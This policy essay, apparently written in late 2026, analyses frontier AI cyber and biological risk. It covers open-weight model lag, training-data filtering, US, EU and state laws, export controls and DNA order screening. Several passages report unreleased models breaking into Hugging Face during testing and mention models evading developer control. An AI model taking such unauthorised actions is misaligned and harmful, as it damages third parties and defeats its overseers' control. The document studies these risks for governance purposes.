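AISI's December results suggest that the delay before open-weight models match closed ones in cyber has held roughly steady since July. The danger still grows, because open-weight models are improving too. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a delay of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. Attackers will still eventually get today's frontier abilities. Martin cites an NCSC forecast that these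 will probably appear in open-weight models in 2027.

Four months is long enough to fix much important software, since even PHP's tiny team needed only 71 days. Getting the fix to users may take much longer. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. Restrictions therefore help most with software that updates itself quickly, and very little with old devices that nobody can update.

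A delay of a few months probably helps defenders less against biological attacks than against cyber attacks. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both areas, and defenders cannot develop and distribute a vaccine for every possible threat in that time. They might be able to improve disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders, but those systems would then have to keep working indefinitely.

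### What one more release adds

People who defend open releases often argue that a new model adds little marginal risk if attackers can already do the same things with an older downloadable model. The idea is sound, but how much risk a release adds depends on what counts as already available.

Suppose that attackers using existing open-weight models carry out 100 serious attacks a year. Closed models are stronger, but their safeguards stop most misuse, so they add only five attacks. If a new open-weight model as capable as the closed ones would raise the total from 105 to 140, its marginal risk is 35 attacks a year. Someone who compared only the models' abilities would put the marginal risk at zero, because equally capable closed models already exist.

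Moonshot says it intends not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But an open-weight model can stay behind that frontier and still give attackers far more capability than they could get before.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model that April. He thought a leak would have led to more incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trouble rather than caused a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable, had been downloadable for over a month without much visible effect. After the PHP emergency and other serious flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was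 I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

A month without reported attacks is weak evidence for Lambert's claim, because serious break-ins can go unnoticed for longer than that. More importantly, software companies had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for months before GLM-5.3 arrived. If that work helped, a leak in April would have done more damage than the same abilities did in the autumn. Lambert is right, though, that finding a usable flaw is only one of several things that must go well for an attack to succeed.

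### The cases for openness and restraint

Some research, including some of AISI's safety research, requires access to a model's weights. Organisations can also run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their needs and pay only for the computing. A hospital could analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company, and a scientist could ask about a virus without a classifier blocking the question.

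Open-weight models also compete with those of a few large American companies. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes an argument that those companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models if they did not see them as a serious threat. This commercial motive is a good reason to check the companies' warnings against independent tests. So far, the British and American results support the warnings about what the models can do, but they do not show how much harm will follow.

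Open-weight models appeal to governments because they offer independence. No government can switch off a copy that a hospital or power company already has. After the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended open-weight models as one of several hedges for countries without a frontier developer. The hedge is incomplete, because a country that relies on Chinese models still depends on Chinese companies to release new ones.

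Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This would help some of the organisations that early-access programmes miss, but only those with staff to act on what a model finds.

The main argument for restraint is that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. If a developer holds back a harmless model for six months, users lose six months of benefits, but the developer can still release it. This argument justifies independent tests before release for any model that would clearly exceed the best downloadable model at hacking or hazardous biology. It also justifies more caution about biology than about hacking, because defenders can do less with a short warning in biology. It doesn't justify holding back every model, since most add little to what people can already download.

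### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers can also try to make a model safe to release by removing hazardous material from its training data. The model should then learn little of the hazardous knowledge that refusal training would leave in place.

The main evidence on filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI. The team removed text on dual-use biology, trained models on the rest, and tested them on questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological threats. These models did badly on the questions but did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted further training, on up to 300 million tokens, intended to restore the knowledge.

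The experiment shows that filtering makes it harder to teach the model the missing material, up to the amount of training the team tried. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong if it means that nobody could ever teach the model this material.

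Research from 2026 suggests how to make filtered knowledge even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and actively suppressed it while training models on filtered data. Restoring it to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. The models also lost some performance on the material the researchers wanted to keep, although this trade-off improved as the models got bigger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's related finding that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models. These trends are encouraging, but the 20-fold figure comes from a model with 1 billion parameters and Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion, while Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as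 many.

Moonshot filtered cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier-sized model, while keeping general coding skills. The results were modest. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, and it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another may be that K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3. If Moonshot filtered only the later training, the new model would have kept what K3 had already learned. Filtering might still work better in biology, where a developer may be able to remove specialised material without weakening many everyday skills.

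Filtering training data can hinder legitimate users even when general test scores do not fall. The developers of the biological model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but many vaccine researchers study those viruses. To give vetted scientists the missing abilities, a developer must train a second model on the full data. The protein study mentions other techniques that can produce both versions, letting the developer publish the weaker one and keep the stronger one for trusted users.

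## Laws, export controls and screening of suppliers

Developers can usually stop filtering their training data, vetting their users or letting outsiders test their models whenever they like, unless a law requires them to continue. The European Union and California now have such laws for the most powerful models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly require developers to assess the risks and disclose their precautions. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, but in June 2026 its use of export-control powers took two models off the market worldwide.

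### Laws in Europe and two US states

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

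The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which outside experts had drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

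The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw one could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

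California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment, including any part outsiders played in it. The law concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades its developer's control, or commits a cyber attack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

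SB 53 mainly makes a company's own framework legally binding, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It does not require outside testing or state approval for a release. Whether a lapse like Anthropic's inactive classifiers would count as a violation depends on what the company promised in its framework. A company can reduce the risk of a penalty by promising less, so the law may also encourage vaguer frameworks.

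Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models that they use internally. This is useful because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still unreleased. However, that break-in might not have had to be reported under SB 53. When a developer loses control of a model, the law generally requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured. The EU code is broader here and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

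Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. But it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

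The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A company that size might care more about bad publicity than about the California fine.

All three laws leave out most specialised biological models, which are not general-purpose and use much less computing. Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold for such models, but it was repealed and no equivalent remains. As training methods improve, a developer could also reach dangerous capabilities with computing below the laws' thresholds. The EU can respond by designating an individual model, but California would have to change its law.

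In December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### The federal order on cyber capabilities

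Trump's main order on dangerous models is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government communications, decides which models qualify.

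Under the order, developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. The public release may come after that. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other requirement for permission before release.

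The order defines covered models by cyber capability alone, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. In practice the most capable models tend to be good at both, so they may well meet the benchmark anyway. But the agencies would be assessing their hacking skills, and the order does not call for any other tests. Biden's order also covered biological, chemical and nuclear threats.

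Keeping a cyber benchmark secret has the same benefits as keeping biology questions private, and it also prevents developers from tuning a model to do badly on the test. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret benchmark is too easy, too hard or out of date, and AISI's experience suggests that cyber tests go out of date within months.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MITRE's, assess models independently under the same secrecy. It also wants published criteria for trusted partners, since a company cannot otherwise know whether it qualifies. Both changes would take some time but reveal little that could help an attacker.

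The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are most urgent. It directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early-access programmes tend to miss these organisations. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in 2027. The service also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract hackers.

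### The export-control directive to Anthropic

In June, Trump signed an order specifying that it did not itself create any power to require licences. Ten days later, his Commerce Department required a single company to get a licence. This did not contradict the order, because Commerce used export-control law, which already lets the government require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad.

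The US Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the country as an export.

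The government cited national security. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the ability of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to find serious software flaws reportedly prompted the directive. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that American customers, whom the directive did not target, had also lost access.

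Commerce restored access in stages, first authorising release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the restrictions following a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned with the new cyber classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Lawyers focused on how new the controls were. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called them "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A similar Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The 2026 letter went further by restricting access to a model that stayed on Anthropic's computers.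 Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The directive applied equally to a British hospital's security team and a foreign spy, but not to an American criminal. Vetting by organisation and purpose, as developers already do for trusted access, is slower but much better targeted. The directive also did nothing about foreign open-weight models, which were only months behind.

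Woodward and Rogoyski say the case proved that even allied countries can lose access within days if they have no frontier developer of their own. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with neighbours, and keep investing in basic security. They accept that few countries could afford to train a frontier model. A guarantee would help only if it bound the US government as well as the company, since Anthropic did not choose to cut off its customers.

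The case for the directive is that it was fast. If the model could help attackers break into major software, waiting for Congress to write a law would have left people exposed. The review took less than three weeks, and the model returned with a stricter safeguard, though the government has not shown publicly that the interruption prevented any attacks. Supporters of stronger regulation could also point out that this was the only case in which a US authority made a developer withdraw a frontier model over its capabilities.

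Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the request was reasonable because other developers cannot tell from a private letter what would make their own models unacceptable.

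### A framework that nobody can read

At a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

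According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Several officials, rather than a single agency, run the review and keep the model in a high-security environment. The company's staff may have only limited access to it during those 30 days.

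Thirty days should be enough for a good deal of cyber testing. GPT-6 Astra typically took less than two days to complete a successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range, so a tester could make many attempts in that time. A laboratory trial in biology like Active Site's would need far longer, since its practical work alone took eight weeks.

A bigger problem is that a review just before launch can come too late. OpenAI suspected that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities while it was still developing the model, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. Limiting staff access during the review would reduce the danger from internal use, but by then the company would have been using the model for months.

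Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework. Nolan points out that this exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, although a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer anyway. American open-weight developers could lose business if customers came to prefer models the government had reviewed. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that groups on the left and right both want the framework published.

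The administration has resisted releasing its framework for testing AI models. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it remained so in mid-October. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reported that the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents.

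Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Nolan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued in a post on X that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the framework "de facto licensing". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) uses much the same phrase.

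The complaint that the framework amounts to licensing is plausible, even though the framework is voluntary. Anthropic had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks, so its competitors had good reason to cooperate with any review the government proposed, and may volunteer because they fear another letter. Publishing the criteria, but not the classified test questions, would address much of both complaints.

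### Two voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. A separate internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved.

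This goes further than EO 14409 in two ways. It covers biological and chemical threats, although not radiological or nuclear ones, and it applies from training onwards, while the government's review comes just before launch. It specifically calls for companies to ensure that their models do not unintentionally hack into other systems. On paper, its outside audit is stronger than anything in SB 53.

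But the accord creates no legal duties. The auditors report to the company's own board, and no public authority can punish a company that ignores them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

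The executive order that Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It is easy to confuse with the accord, but it does not deal with safety testing.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers.

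Shared warnings could still be useful, because a flaw in one company's test environment may also exist in other companies' environments. Companies can share these warnings without agreeing on how dangerous a model has to be before they withhold it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 left that threshold to each company.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who tests | What developers disclose | Who can stop a release |
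|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | Framework, model reports and incidents, to the AI Office | The Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal, but does not approve releases |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | No state authority |
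| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Developer | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | No state authority |
| EO 14409 and its framework | Cyber ability on a classified benchmark | Federal agencies | The model itself, to the government | Nobody, under the order |
| White House accord | Signing, for frontier models | Developer and outside auditor | Audit results, to the board | The company |
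| Paris Call | Signing | Outsiders "where appropriate" | Warnings of serious incidents, to other signatories | The company |
| Export-control letter | A decision by the Commerce Department | No set procedure | Whatever a licence application requires | The Commerce Department, for foreign users |

The binding laws are strongest on disclosure, while the federal framework's main strength is that government experts can test a model before its release. None of these arrangements combines independent testing with a clear legal power to block a dangerous release.

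### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to fill that gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep theirs.

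The proposals differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay the release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act's approach is safer if the regulator is understaffed, while the FRONTIER Act's is less likely to delay harmless models. Without standards, though, developers might find it hard to predict when a model will be blocked, which was also Anthropic's complaint about the export-control letter.

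Trahan argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA has more expertise in cyber attacks than any civilian body, but it may not be the best judge of whether a model should exist, because it has an interest in using it. Three days after EO 14409, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

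The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach furthest into the companies. It would place government evaluators inside them, which would help with dangers that appear during training. It would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so the victim in a case like Hugging Face's would have a claim even though no person had ordered the attack. The Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

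Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. Any law written around a particular test or level of ability would probably need updating before it took effect. The draft's provisions on evaluators and liability would stay relevant longer, because they do not depend on a fixed level of ability.

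### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Other laws can regulate the physical work that follows AI's advice. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which make sequences to order. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what the DNA is for before deciding whether to fill the order.

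A match can come from a legitimate customer, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need DNA from dangerous pathogens. The supplier can judge the order with more information than a chatbot has, since it knows the customer's institution and delivery address and can check whether the laboratory has a good reason and permission for the work. Screening also works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all, which makes it especially valuable now that developers cannot control every capable model.

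In most places, screening has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen both orders and customers, and the consortium estimates that they represent about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The guidance Britain published in 2024 is also voluntary.

The United States has tried to use research funding instead. In 2024, under Biden's order on AI, the White House issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. His AI Action Plan that July backed screening again and called for enforcement in place of suppliers' own assurances. Even a well-enforced funding rule would not cover private companies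 or anyone else who spends their own money.

Legislators have proposed making screening compulsory. In January 2026, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write rules for suppliers. The European Commission had included screening duties in its proposed Biotech Act a month earlier. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws, since they now pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

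Getting more suppliers to screen their orders matters more than making the screening software near-perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers with 80 per cent of the market screen their orders and catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If malicious customers chose suppliers at random, screening would catch 72 per cent of their orders. If half of those customers instead avoided suppliers that screen, it would catch only 36 per cent. Software that caught 99 per cent would raise this to about 40 per cent, while a rule that covered every supplier would raise it to 90 per cent even with the old software.

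National laws can't achieve that alone, because suppliers ship across borders. Countries would need similar rules, or at least a requirement that imported DNA come from a supplier that screens. The rules would also have to cover the makers of machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves, because no outside supplier then receives an order to screen.

Screening software must also keep up with AI tools that design new proteins, because it mainly checks for resemblance to known threats. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, describes how its team worked with suppliers to improve their software for this purpose. Such updates are a small burden compared with restricting AI models, and they don't stop biologists from asking those models questions.

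When a novice plans a biological attack with an AI's advice, a DNA supplier may be the first person outside the plot who has both a reason to ask questions and the power to refuse. DNA screening does not prevent cyber attacks, and it would not stop an insider who already works with a pathogen, as the FBI believed the 2001 anthrax attacker did. Chemical suppliers and the owners of radioactive sources have their own controls, some of them much older than DNA screening and backed by law.
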